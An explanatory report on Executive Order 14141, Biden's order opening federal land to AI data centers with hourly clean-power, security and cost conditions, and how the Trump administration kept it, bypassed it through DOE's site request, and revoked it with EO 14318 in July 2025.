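# How the Trump administration kept, revoked and replaced Executive Order 14141 on AI data centers

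## What Executive Order 14141 required

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order (EO) 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before he left office. His successor, Donald Trump, revoked Biden's main order on AI safety, EO 14110, on the day he took office, but left EO 14141 in force that January. Trump revoked EO 14141 on July 23, 2025, through section 4 of EO 14318, according to the U.S. Code notes in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

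EO 14141 covered the large data centers where companies train AI models, and the power plants and lines that supply them. It offered companies the use of federal land, faster permits and help connecting to the grid. In return, they would have to bring their own new clean electricity, pay the full cost and accept security conditions. *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), the order's official text, reserved the sites for a "frontier AI data center", meaning one able to develop models that roughly match or surpass the state of the art. Biden's stated aim was to keep development of such models in the United States without raising other customers' electricity bills.

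### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, addressed mostly to federal agencies. The Constitution does not mention such orders. Richards's *Executive Orders* (2021), a guide written for Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only when it rests on a power that the Constitution gives the president or that Congress has delegated to him. A president cannot use an order to repeal a statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) stresses that an order also cannot draw more money from the Treasury than Congress has appropriated.

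An executive order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down or someone with the power to do so changes or revokes it. A new president can usually do this by signing a new order, for any reason and without consulting Congress, unless Congress has written the old order into statute. Richards gives the example of a 1992 order that required federal contractors to tell workers they did not have to join a union. Clinton revoked it in 1993, George W. Bush revoked the revocation in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009.

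EO 14141 gave the Department of Defense and the Department of Energy (DOE) no new power to lease land. Under section 4(d), each secretary first had to determine whether existing law allowed a lease of each chosen site. Section 11 made the whole program depend on available appropriations and gave outside parties no right to enforce the order in court. The order's conditions on companies would bind a company only once it had signed a lease containing them.

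### From a list of sites to a working data center

The first deadline in Section 4 was February 28, 2025, six weeks after the signing. By then, the Departments of Defense and Energy each had to identify, if possible, at least three sites for data centers on land they managed. The order favored sites with suitable terrain and nearby high-voltage lines, and sites where construction would do little harm to wetlands, endangered species or local health. It also favored communities that wanted to host a data center.

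Because the power plants might need land of their own, the order required the Department of the Interior's Bureau of Land Management to find sites for clean power facilities by March 15, with enough acreage where feasible to match the needs of the data centers. Land on which a developer already held a grid connection agreement for a clean power project got priority. By the same date, Interior was to designate, if possible, at least five "Priority Geothermal Zones", regions with high potential for generating electricity from underground heat. DOE was to require transmission companies to report where they had unused connection capacity, and to put the owners of that capacity in touch with the winning developers.

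By March 31 Defense and DOE were to open competitive solicitations, which would close within 30 days. An applicant had to name a site and submit its construction timeline, its financing and a plan for dismantling the facility. It also had to describe the AI training it intended to do there and how it would secure the laboratory. The short deadline favored companies that had already made such plans. DOE and Defense were to offer smaller companies technical help and to select at least one qualified joint bid from small or medium-sized organizations, if any came in, so far as the two secretaries judged this to be in the public interest.

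The departments were to name winners by June 30 and, by the same day, finish the frameworks under which winners could apply for permits and a lease. The lease would set targets of starting construction of the data center by January 1, 2026, and running the site at full capacity by December 31, 2027. Both targets were subject to the requirements of the permitting statutes.

One of the sixteen criteria for selecting applicants was their plan to use "high labor standards", such as paying prevailing wages (the going local rate for a trade), hiring registered apprentices and signing a project labor agreement, which is a collective bargaining agreement made before hiring begins. A weak plan could hurt an applicant's chances, but none of the ten required lease terms set a wage or required a developer to sign a labor agreement, so union labor was not a condition of building on a federal site.

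### Clean power, hour by hour

The most demanding lease term, section 4(h)(ii), required a developer to have procured enough new clean generation to meet its data center's planned needs by the time the center was operating. This had to include power that matched the center's use "on an hourly basis" and that the grid could deliver to it. The generation also needed "capacity value", roughly a plant's contribution to meeting demand when the system is under strain. These requirements reflected the order's aim, set out in section 2, of stopping new data centers from taking clean power away from other users, straining the grid or raising its emissions.

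The order defined "clean" power as any generation that emits little or no carbon dioxide in operation, which included nuclear fission and fusion as well as renewables such as solar, wind, hydroelectric and geothermal power. Plants burning fossil fuels qualified only if they captured at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide over a year and stored it permanently. The order also gave the Departments of Defense and Energy 180 days to list up to ten sites suited to new reactors that could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035.

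The hourly requirement differed from common corporate practice. A company that reports running on 100 percent clean electricity has usually compared the clean power it bought over a year with the power it used that year. As *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) explains, this annual matching ignores when and where the electricity is consumed. Hourly matching makes the comparison for each hour, so a surplus at noon cannot offset a shortfall at midnight.

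A simple case shows how much this matters. Take a data center that draws a constant 1,000 megawatts (MW), day and night:

- It uses 1,000 MW × 24 hours = 24,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day.
- Its owner contracts for 4,000 MW of solar panels with a capacity factor of 25 percent, meaning that over a year they produce a quarter of what they would if they ran at full power all the time.
- On an average day the panels produce 4,000 MW × 24 hours × 0.25 = 24,000 MWh.

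The totals are equal, so the contract passes annual matching. The contract fails hourly matching because the panels produce nothing at night, while the data center still draws 1,000 MW. The assumed capacity factor is realistic. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) reports averages from 17 percent in the least sunny American regions to 31 percent in the sunniest.

Unmatched demand in any hour is the load minus the clean supply, or zero if supply is larger. Here, twelve hours of darkness leave a gap of at least 12,000 MWh, half of the day's use, and weak morning and evening sun widens it. *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), a theoretical and empirical study of AI's power demand, uses the same measure and shows that a contract sized to annual consumption still leaves a gap. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (2025), a paper from Google, notes that companies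 matching all their annual use with solar or wind may still rely on carbon-emitting grid power for over half of it.

A developer could close the gap with batteries, which the order allowed, or with sources that run at night. Batteries would have to shift those 12,000 MWh every day. According to Seel and colleagues, the batteries at new American solar projects in 2024 averaged 0.57 MW for each megawatt of solar and could discharge at full power for 3.3 hours. At that ratio, this solar farm's batteries would hold about 7,500 MWh, well short of the 12,000 needed. Even batteries of the usual size added $36 per MWh before tax credits to the cost of a solar project's power, which averaged $60 without them. Nuclear plants suit a constant load much better. Their 2025 capacity factor was 91 percent, against 24.4 percent for large solar plants, according to North American Clean Energy's *Renewables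 Are 30% of U.S. Electrical Generation* (2026). New reactors, however, were hardly a realistic way to meet a 2027 deadline.

There is a fair case for the looser method. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* credits annual contracts with speeding up the construction of clean power and points out that many regions lack the hourly data a stricter method needs. That lack of data matters little for a single new data center, because its owner can meter both its own load and the plants it has under contract. The GHG Protocol writes the most widely used rules for corporate emissions accounting. Its *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation* favors hourly matching with deliverability as more accurate, because fewer companies would report using power that could never have reached them. The main cost of the order's rule was the extra storage and generation, which the developer had to pay for.

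### The other lease terms

The order required developers to pay fair market value for the land and to cover the costs of the agencies' environmental reviews, any new transmission the site needed, and eventually taking the facility down. The purpose was to keep these costs off other people's electricity bills. The order also required DOE to report to the president within 180 days on how AI data centers affect electricity prices.

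Several terms concerned security. Developers had to follow federal standards for protecting their buildings, computers, supply chains and model weights, the numbers that make up a finished AI model. They had to sign a memorandum of understanding with the AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the government's standards agency, NIST. The memorandum would cover joint research and evaluations of the national-security and other significant risks of models they developed or ran on the site. Developers also had to disclose who was investing in the project and limit the role of anyone whom the Secretary of Defense or Energy considered a security concern. The government would get access to the models for national-security uses on terms at least as good as market rates.

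Two further terms served industrial policy. A developer had to buy an "appropriate share" of its most advanced chips from American factories as far as practicable, or else produce a plan to qualify such chips for later use. It also had to draw up plans for renting spare computing capacity to startups and small firms on nondiscriminatory terms. Defense and DOE were to impose these and the other terms only to the extent that their legal authority and the public interest allowed, which gave a secretary some room to weaken a condition without any change to the order.

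### Environmental review and permits

Leasing federal land for a data center ordinarily triggers the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major federal actions before deciding on them. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) describes the law as purely procedural, meaning that an agency must consider the harm but may still go ahead. The statute allows two years for a full environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of review, and one year for the shorter environmental assessment. EO 14141 aimed to have every construction permit issued by the end of 2025, six months after the winners were to be named.

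Sections 7 and 9 relied on two existing shortcuts to narrow that difference. One was programmatic review, a single study of a whole class of projects that later reviews can build on. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may rely on such a study for five years without redoing the analysis, unless substantial new circumstances or information arise. Defense was to lead a programmatic review of AI data centers and publish it when the solicitations closed, or as soon as possible afterward. The review of each site could then focus on local matters. Interior was to begin a similar review of geothermal plants within 60 days.

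The other shortcut was the categorical exclusion. When an agency finds that a type of action normally has no significant environmental effect, it can exclude that type from both the assessment and the impact statement, though agencies have typically still checked each site for unusual circumstances. Agencies handle most actions subject to NEPA through exclusions. *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) puts the total number of federal actions subject to the law at over 100,000 a year. EO 14141 gave agencies 60 days to look for exclusions that could support AI infrastructure on federal sites and 120 days, until mid-May 2025, to propose new ones or adopt suitable ones from other agencies. New exclusions had to comply with the government-wide NEPA regulations of the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. According to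 the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, the council withdrew those regulations effective April 11, 2025, about a month before the 120-day deadline.

The order required agencies to assign dedicated permitting staff and the Army Corps of Engineers to decide on water permits for the sites by the end of 2025 if the law allowed. It also pointed developers to FAST-41, a program that Congress created in 2015 to coordinate the permitting of large infrastructure projects. A project in FAST-41 still needs all its permits, but according to the Permitting Council's *FAST-41 Fact Sheet*, it gets a public timetable covering every federal review, and in some cases an agency cannot move a deadline without approval from the council's executive director.

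To enter FAST-41 by the standard route, a project must fall under NEPA, probably cost more than $200 million and not qualify for an abbreviated review (Permitting Council, 2026). A data center that obtained a categorical exclusion might therefore not qualify, so the exclusion and FAST-41 were partly alternatives. Data storage was already an eligible sector before Biden signed the order, but developers had not used the program for data centers. The first data center project to enter, an expansion near Richmond, Virginia, did so only in April 2026, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026).

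## Why the order survived January 2025 and what became of it by July

EO 14141's prospects under a new president looked poor on the day Biden signed it. Roll Call's *Biden opens federal land for AI development* (2025) reported that the order mentioned "clean power" a dozen times and closely fitted the climate measures Trump had promised to revoke. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which Trump signed six days later, on January 20, revoked 78 of Biden's actions but not EO 14141. The revoked actions included EO 14110, the 2023 order on AI safety, and several of Biden's main climate orders, among them one that used federal purchasing to promote clean energy.

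The dates of the actions on the list do not suggest that EO 14141, then six days old, came too late for the drafters to include. Seventeen of the 78 actions are from January 2025. Two are memoranda that Biden issued on January 14, the same day as EO 14141, including one on Cuba's designation as a state sponsor of terrorism. Another, EO 14143, dates from January 16 and concerned federal jobs for alumni of the AmeriCorps service program.

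Lateness could still have played a smaller part in the order's survival. Twelve of those seventeen actions only settled who would stand in as head of an agency, and two closed offshore waters to oil and gas leasing. A new administration could decide on these quickly. EO 14141 fills 21 pages of the Federal Register and combines faster permits, which Republicans liked, with climate and labor conditions they did not like. The drafters may have put it aside for later, which EO 14148 allowed by giving two White House policy directors 45 days to propose more Biden actions for rescission.

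### The evidence on motive

On January 21, President Trump came closest to explaining why he had kept the order. A reporter at a White House event asked whether he would rescind Biden's order opening federal land to data centers and energy production. Trump answered, "No, I wouldn't do that," adding that it sounded like something he would like and that he wanted to see federal land opened for data centers (Trump, 2025, *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*).

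Journalists took this as a decision to keep the order. NPR's *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies* (Shivaram, 2025) described it as a last-minute Biden measure that Trump wanted to keep. In April an Associated Press story in The Independent reported that Trump had "no interest in rescinding" it. Both stories quote the January 21 answer, so they add little evidence beyond it.

Trump's answer is good evidence that he liked the idea of using federal land, but weaker evidence about EO 14141. He had not raised the subject, and he first had to ask which centers the reporter meant. He seems to have been reacting to the reporter's one-line summary, which left out the conditions on clean power, labor and security. He also spoke the day after he signed EO 14148, so the remark cannot show directly why his staff had left EO 14141 off that order's list.

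Trump held the event to announce Stargate, a new company through which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle planned to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. He had little reason to cancel an offer of land for data centers the same week. But Stargate did not need EO 14141. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said at the event that the first buildings were already going up in Texas, and GovCIO Media's *Trump Signs AI EO to Reorient Federal Tech Approach* (2025) found it unclear how the venture would work with Biden's order. Trump instead promised to use emergency declarations to speed up construction and to let the companies build power plants next to their data centers. He said nothing about how clean those plants had to be.

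Two days later he signed a new AI order, the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). It set a general policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance" and gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. It also directed them to review what agencies had done under EO 14110 and identify anything that obstructed the new policy. The review did not extend to EO 14141, which suggests that the White House objected mainly to Biden's rules for AI models and saw data center construction as a separate matter.

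Some Republicans had made that distinction before the inauguration. On January 16, Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported that they thought the order matched some of their own goals, even though Trump had promised to scrap Biden's AI policies. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued that the order was worth keeping for its likely benefits to American AI. The White House therefore had arguments for keeping the order, but nothing shows that anyone there relied on them.

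The law firm Wiley Rein's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) noted in late January that Trump had also left in place EO 14144, a Biden order on cybersecurity with a section on AI. Since two of Biden's last orders touching on AI survived the first week, there is less need to explain EO 14141's survival by a special liking for it. Perhaps the administration had not yet dealt with either order.

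That possibility became less likely on March 14, when Trump signed his second round of rescissions, EO 14236, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. His advisers had by then spent weeks listing more Biden actions to cancel. The new order revoked 18 more and again left EO 14141 in place. A reporter had asked Trump about EO 14141 by subject, so the White House is unlikely to have overlooked it for nearly eight weeks.

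Most plausibly, Trump wanted the land program and his staff saw no hurry to remove the rest. No leases had been signed, so Biden's conditions did not yet bind anyone and leaving them in place did little harm. The action plan due in July was a natural occasion to replace them. This is an inference, since none of EO 14148, EO 14179 and EO 14236 gives a reason for leaving any order out, and no official is known to have explained the choice.

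### What the order lost while it stood

EO 14141 relied on other Biden documents for some of its detail, and the Trump White House canceled or reopened them in its first two months.

The security terms weakened first. According to the Federal Register text, the standards for protecting data centers and model weights were to incorporate guidelines that NIST had developed under two earlier orders, EO 14110 and a 2021 cybersecurity order, EO 14028. Revoking EO 14110 left the guidelines NIST had already written under it in place but exposed them to review under EO 14179, which directed agencies to suspend, revise or rescind work that conflicted with the new policy. EO 14028 was on neither list of rescissions, so the Department of Commerce still had one of its two sources for the standards.

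The terms on government use of AI models also became somewhat less certain. EO 14141 referred to a White House budget office memorandum, M-24-18, for ways to avoid dependence on a single vendor. EO 14179 gave the budget office 60 days to revise that memorandum. EO 14141 also referred to National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden had issued in October 2024, for the wider aims of military and intelligence use. EO 14148 had ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, and Trump canceled two of them in March, but not Memorandum 25.

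EO 14236 then weakened the labor criterion by revoking EO 14126, a September 2024 order on jobs and investment, along with another Biden order on registered apprenticeships. EO 14141 had asked the two departments to consider whether applicants would adopt high labor standards "as set forth in" EO 14126. Although Trump had now rejected the policy behind the criterion, it remained in EO 14141, and a secretary could still have scored bids on the labor standards that the order itself named.

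The clean power requirement in section 4(h)(ii) had no such dependence. EO 14141 defined clean power in its own text, and neither round of rescissions changed that text. But DOE left the requirement out when it took up the land program in April.

### DOE's request for information

On April 3, 2025, DOE announced that it had identified 16 federal sites where companies might build data centers together with new power plants. Its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) was signed on March 21 and appeared in the Federal Register on April 7, with responses due a month later.

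DOE used the document to ask developers, grid operators, tribes and local communities about matters such as the land and water a data center would need, preferred lease lengths and possible harm to neighbors. DOE stressed that it was not soliciting bids and had made no decision about any site.

Eleven of the sites were national laboratories: Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermi, Idaho, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Princeton Plasma Physics, Sandia, the National Energy Technology Laboratory and the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Two were former uranium enrichment plants at Paducah and Portsmouth. The other three were the Savannah River Site, the Pantex Plant and the Kansas City National Security Campus, which belong to the nuclear weapons complex.

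Only some of the 16 sites were realistic candidates for the gigawatt-scale data centers that Biden's order envisioned. DOE described Paducah as a 3,556-acre site designed for up to 3 gigawatts of power, and Portsmouth as nearly as large, with 2.2 gigawatts. Sandia had found two plots of about nine acres each. Los Alamos warned that without new power sources it would be limited to 100 megawatts for all its high-performance computing and AI. The land offered at Pacific Northwest was no longer federal, since DOE had transferred it to the city of Richland in 2015.

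Much of the plan resembled EO 14141. DOE wanted construction to begin by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, both within a day of the order's targets. Its definition of "AI infrastructure" was close to Biden's. DOE also suggested that developers might have to cover all the costs of their projects, including those of transmission companies, as the order had required. It turned some of Biden's other lease terms into questions, asking which data center components American factories could supply and whether companies would share computing power with researchers. The document has no equivalent of the order's agreement with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models.

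DOE's request also omitted EO 14141's clean power requirement. The law firm Perkins Coie's *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands* (2025) judged the request "largely consistent" with the order but singled out this difference. DOE expressed interest in nuclear reactors, advanced geothermal plants, fuel cells, carbon capture and energy storage, but required none of them. It also asked what developers would need to know to build fossil-fuel plants, including "capture-ready" ones, which can have carbon capture added later. Such a plant would not have met EO 14141's definition of clean power until its capture equipment was running. Brookhaven's entry included an artist's impression of a 750 MW gas plant that could power its data center.

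Biden and Trump both supported nuclear power and had been speeding up the licensing of new reactors, according to an Associated Press story carried by KRWG (2025).

DOE did not mention EO 14141, although the order was still in force. The request described the effort as aligned with EO 14179, and the press release, *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country for Data Center* (2025), added a second Trump order, "Unleashing American Energy". EO 14179 supplied a goal but contains nothing about federal land or data centers. The instruction to find sites was in Biden's order, EO 14141.

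Axios' *DOE eyes 16 federal sites for possible AI data centers* (2025) still traced the idea to EO 14141. Marshall and Plautz (2025), in *Chris Wright elaborates on DOE data center build-out, job cuts*, wrote that the announcement echoed Biden's plan. They also quoted Josh Levi, president of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, who said its members had recommended the concept to the White House science office in March.

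The industry's advice may have helped, but DOE had probably started before it arrived. The site descriptions attached to the request read like answers to an earlier internal call. Los Alamos wrote of "responding to this call", and Oak Ridge offered land for "the President's AI Infrastructure initiative" without naming the president. EO 14141's February 28 deadline for finding sites is the most likely reason for such a call, though none of the descriptions gives the date or origin of one.

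DOE could proceed without relying on EO 14141 because its power to lease land came from statutes, chiefly the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Under an earlier Biden program, it had already identified 35,000 acres at five former weapons sites for clean energy and, according to Perkins Coie, selected several solar projects. In its request, DOE pointed to that program for examples of possible lease terms. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told reporters that private companies would fund the data centers. He suggested they might make lease payments and give the host laboratory some of the computing power in return for the land.

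### The deadlines

The request for information came three days after EO 14141's deadline for opening formal competitions. The table compares the order's main deadlines with what the agencies are known to have done.

| Due in 2025 | Task under EO 14141 | Known action |
|---|---|---|
| February 28 | Defense and DOE each find at least three sites, if possible | DOE announced 16 on April 3; the Air Force began studying its bases in early 2025 |
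| March 15 | Interior finds land for clean power and, if possible, designates five geothermal zones | No public list or designation known |
| March 31 | Defense and DOE open solicitations | DOE issued a request for information on April 3; the Air Force first sought bids on October 15 |
| Mid-May | DOE lists underused grid connection points | No public list known |
| June 30 | Defense and DOE name winners and finish lease frameworks | None known |
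| Mid-July | DOE reports to the president on electricity prices | No public report known |

Some of these gaps are stronger evidence of a missed deadline than others. The February deadline required the departments only to identify sites, which they could have done privately, so DOE may have met it. The price report was for the president and might never have become public. But a solicitation has to be public to work, and the order required Defense and DOE to announce their sites when they issued one. The lack of any notice by March 31 is therefore strong evidence that they missed that deadline. Without a solicitation, they would have had no proposals to choose from by the June deadline for naming winners.

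The record for the Department of Defense is especially thin. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land* (2025) reported that the Air Force had been studying locations since early 2025, after a January order from Trump told the Secretary of Defense to identify suitable sites on military installations. EO 14179, the January Trump order that the Air Force cites, contains no such instruction. EO 14141 did tell the secretary to look for sites, so the early work may have begun under Biden's order. The Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* does not settle this, since it describes the leasing effort as a response to EO 14179 and EO 14318, Trump's July order, and omits EO 14141.

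On May 29 the Department of the Interior (2025) pursued one of the order's aims by other means, announcing emergency procedures to review geothermal projects faster. It based them on the national energy emergency that Trump had declared on January 20, and presented them as a way to strengthen national security and American "Energy Dominance".

DOE was still choosing among its 16 sites when Trump revoked EO 14141 on July 23. The next day, it announced the four it had selected (Marshall, 2025, *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land*).

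## What the July 2025 plan and order changed

The White House issued two documents on AI infrastructure on July 23, 2025. *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) made policy recommendations. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the plan is not formally binding and does not require any agency to act. EO 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), gave agencies instructions, and its section 4 revoked EO 14141 in one sentence.

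That sentence came with no transition clause, so agencies had no guidance on work they had begun under EO 14141 or on reports they still owed. The revocation also ended some duties that were not due until January 2026. The Department of Defense was to write rules protecting the computing hardware on its sites, and Defense and DOE were to plan new reactors for AI data centers.

### What the AI Action Plan recommended

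The plan never mentions EO 14141. In its introduction, three of Trump's advisers wrote that he had rescinded Biden's "dangerous actions on day one", although he had left EO 14141 in force that day. The plan names only one Biden order as rescinded, EO 14110 on AI safety.

Several of the plan's recommendations on permits resembled Biden's, including new categorical exclusions for data centers and the extension of FAST-41 to every eligible data center and energy project. The plan went further on water, suggesting a nationwide permit for filling wetlands and streams that would cover sites the size of a modern AI data center and require no advance notice to the Army Corps of Engineers. It also recommended loosening rules under the main air, water and contaminated-land laws, and called for agencies with large land holdings to find sites for data centers and their power plants.

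The plan advised against closing important power plants early and suggested that large electricity users manage their demand when the grid is under strain. It called for faster grid connections for "reliable, dispatchable power sources" and named advanced geothermal, nuclear fission and fusion as new technologies to embrace.

The plan kept some of Biden's security aims without making them conditions of a lease. It called for new technical standards for high-security data centers that military and intelligence agencies would use, and for keeping foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure. Under the plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute) would evaluate advanced models for national-security risks "in partnership with" their developers. EO 14318 did not make any of these recommendations mandatory.

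Industry liked the plan. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the chip designer Arm, which expected faster construction of data centers, and the Business Roundtable, which backed the permitting reforms. The White House picked those quotations, so they are a poor guide to the range of opinion. TechTarget reported support from a less obvious source, Varun Krovi, executive director of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, who called the plan "coherent and comprehensive" and praised its measures on security, chip production and export controls.

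### Did EO 14141 impose "DEI and climate requirements"?

In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House justified the revocation by claiming that EO 14141 would have burdened data centers on federal land with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) refers to policies meant to widen opportunities for groups that have faced discrimination.

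The climate half of the claim is fair. Besides the clean power condition, EO 14141 directed DOE to draft reporting rules covering the greenhouse gases released in building a data center, along with its water use and waste heat. DOE also had to set up a voluntary efficiency challenge, partly to bring "power usage effectiveness", a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use, below 1.1 on federal sites. Cooling and other overhead would then add less than 10 percent to the computers' own consumption.

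The DEI half is wrong, because the Federal Register text contains no diversity, equity or inclusion requirement. All three words appear, but in other senses. "Diversity" refers to geology, "inclusion" refers to including suitable terrain, and "equity" is part of a stock legal phrase about suing the government. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, nonetheless told clients that the order had set extensive DEI requirements.

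Critics may have had other terms in mind:

- **Labor:** The selection criteria favored high labor standards, including project labor agreements.
- **Communities:** The departments were to prefer sites where the cancer risk from air pollution was no higher than the national average. The White House budget office was to recommend ways of consulting people nearby, and agencies had to consult affected tribes.
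- **Small firms:** The terms on joint bids and spare computing capacity favored startups and smaller companies.

Biden had promoted some of these terms himself. The White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) stressed respect for local communities and computing capacity for startups. An analysis in the National Law Review described the order as fostering "inclusivity". But none of these terms favored anyone by race or sex. If EO 14141 included a diversity condition by reference, it most likely did so through EO 14126, the labor order it cited, which Trump had revoked four months earlier.

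### Power: from clean to dispatchable

EO 14318 places no condition on where a data center gets its electricity. The revocation of EO 14141 ended both the requirement for new clean supply, matched hour by hour, and the carbon-capture rule for fossil-fuel plants.

The new order instead lists the kinds of power equipment eligible for federal help: gas turbines, equipment for coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, and equipment for any other "dispatchable baseload" source. It does not list wind or solar. Operators can turn a dispatchable plant up or down as needed, while a baseload plant runs steadily for long periods.

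Despite that omission, a data center can still qualify for help whatever powers it. The order's definition also extends to infrastructure on which data centers "depend", and a developer could argue that this includes its solar farm. A gas plant would be covered without that argument, even if it had no carbon capture.

EO 14141 already addressed reliability by requiring clean supply in every hour, so the two orders differ over emissions rather than reliability. The July 2025 order's list makes coal plants and ordinary gas plants eligible for support, though they could not have met Biden's condition.

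The order also changed who might pay for projects. EO 14141 made developers cover the cost of new transmission and asked agencies only to consider whether existing loan programs could help. EO 14318 has no equivalent rule on transmission costs, and it directs the Department of Commerce to launch a financial support initiative, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy a project's output. Commerce still needs money and legal authority from Congress to provide any of this support.

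### Which projects qualify

EO 14141 was written for frontier AI data centers. EO 14318 has no such limit. It defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI, whether for training models, running them, simulation or generating synthetic data. A "Covered Component Project" is a supporting project, such as a power plant, a transmission line or a chip factory. Either becomes a Qualifying Project if it meets any one of four tests:

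- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 MW of electric load.
- It protects national security.
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

Any Data Center Project should pass the second test, because the definition of the term already requires more than 100 MW of new load. The other three tests therefore matter mainly for supporting projects. For example, a gas plant adds power supply rather than load, but it could qualify through its cost.

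EO 14318 also extends permitting help to projects on private land. Biden's order mostly reserved faster permits for federal sites, although its review of nationwide water permits covered AI data centers anywhere. The new order directs the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to speed up permitting on "Federal and non-Federal lands", and the order's FAST-41 and water provisions apply to any Qualifying Project. A company can seek this help without accepting a federal lease or any conditions that come with one.

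### How the permitting steps compare

Biden had given agencies 120 days to propose new categorical exclusions, which they could adopt only after public comment. Trump gave agencies 10 days to report the exclusions they already had. He set no deadline for new ones but allowed each agency to justify them on "any sufficient basis" it chose. Neither order changed the legal test for an exclusion.

Under EO 14141, a developer had to apply to the FAST-41 permitting program and meet its criteria. EO 14318 added an easier first step. Once an agency identifies a Qualifying Project, the Permitting Council's executive director may list it as a "transparency project" with a public permitting schedule. The director must then speed up eligible projects' transition to full FAST-41 coverage. If a project doesn't meet the standard criteria, the council may consider other routes to coverage, which could help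 a data center that would otherwise be ineligible because it has a categorical exclusion. Even so, the first data center didn't enter the program until April 2026, nine months after the order.

**Programmatic review.** Trump's order omits the general NEPA studies of AI data centers and geothermal plants that Biden wanted. It uses programmatic review for the Endangered Species Act, which requires agencies to consult federal wildlife officials about projects that may harm protected species. Once Interior and DOE had identified sites, a single consultation would cover common construction work for ten years. Biden's order had called for separate consultations on each chosen site, to finish within 90 days where feasible.

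The two orders are similar on Army Corps permits. Biden gave the Corps 180 days to list nationwide permits that could help build data centers, and told it to create new ones where appropriate. Trump gave the Army 180 days, until January 19, 2026, to decide whether Qualifying Projects needed their own nationwide permit.

**EPA rules and contaminated land.** Biden asked EPA to help developers and state officials through the existing air-permit process, and to make sure developers published their compliance data. Trump told EPA to write or change regulations under the laws on clean air, clean water, toxic substances and contaminated sites. It also had to find suitable brownfields (land whose reuse is complicated by pollution) and Superfund sites (polluted sites in a federal cleanup program) and, within 180 days, publish guidance on reusing them.

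EPA could not make the rule changes quickly. The environmental law firm Beveridge & Diamond warned in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order to Facilitate Data Center Development* that many parts of the order depended on changing regulations, which would take a long time and probably bring lawsuits.

### Federal money and the 50 percent presumption

NEPA applies only to "major Federal actions", which the statute defines to exclude financial aid when the agency giving it lacks enough control over how the recipient uses it. Section 5(c) of EO 14318 requires agencies to presume that they lack substantial control if federal aid makes up less than 50 percent of a project's total cost.

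Take a $2 billion data center:

- Federal aid of $900 million is 45 percent of the cost. The agency presumes that the aid does not trigger NEPA.
- Federal aid of $1.1 billion is 55 percent. The agency gets no presumption and has to judge how much control it has.

Aid of exactly $1 billion gets no presumption either. Aid at or above that amount does not automatically require a review, since an agency could give $1.1 billion and still have little say in how the developer spends it.

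The shortcut is weak because the statutory test is control, which a percentage of funding doesn't measure. An agency that provides 10 percent of the cost but approves the design may have more control than one that guarantees a large loan and has no further role. A court could reject the presumption in such a case because an executive order cannot change the statute.

The presumption does not cover leases, because when DOE or the Air Force leases land for a data center, it is deciding how to use its own property rather than giving financial aid. The lease therefore still needs a NEPA review unless a categorical exclusion or another exemption applies. If the $2 billion data center stood on federal land, its lease could need a review even if its $900 million of aid did not. A wetlands permit would also be a separate federal decision.

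### NEPA rules in 2025 and 2026

The government-wide NEPA regulations that EO 14141 relied on were already gone when Trump revoked the order. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025) took effect in April 2025, and the Council's final rule of the same name (2026) confirmed the removal on January 8, 2026.

Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces the council's decision to rescind its rules to a 2024 appeals court ruling that it had no power to issue binding regulations, and to a Trump order of January 2025. EO 14318 did not prompt the decision. The law firm Pillsbury says each agency's own procedures are now the main working rules. A developer that needs decisions from several agencies may face several sets of procedures.

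The White House's *CEQ Fixes Decades-Long Permitting Failure Through Deregulation* (2026) presented the repeal of CEQ's NEPA regulations as completed permitting reform. Orrick's *CEQ Issues Final Rule Eliminating NEPA Regulations* (2026) was more cautious, noting that permitting problems under other laws remain. NEPA itself remains in force.

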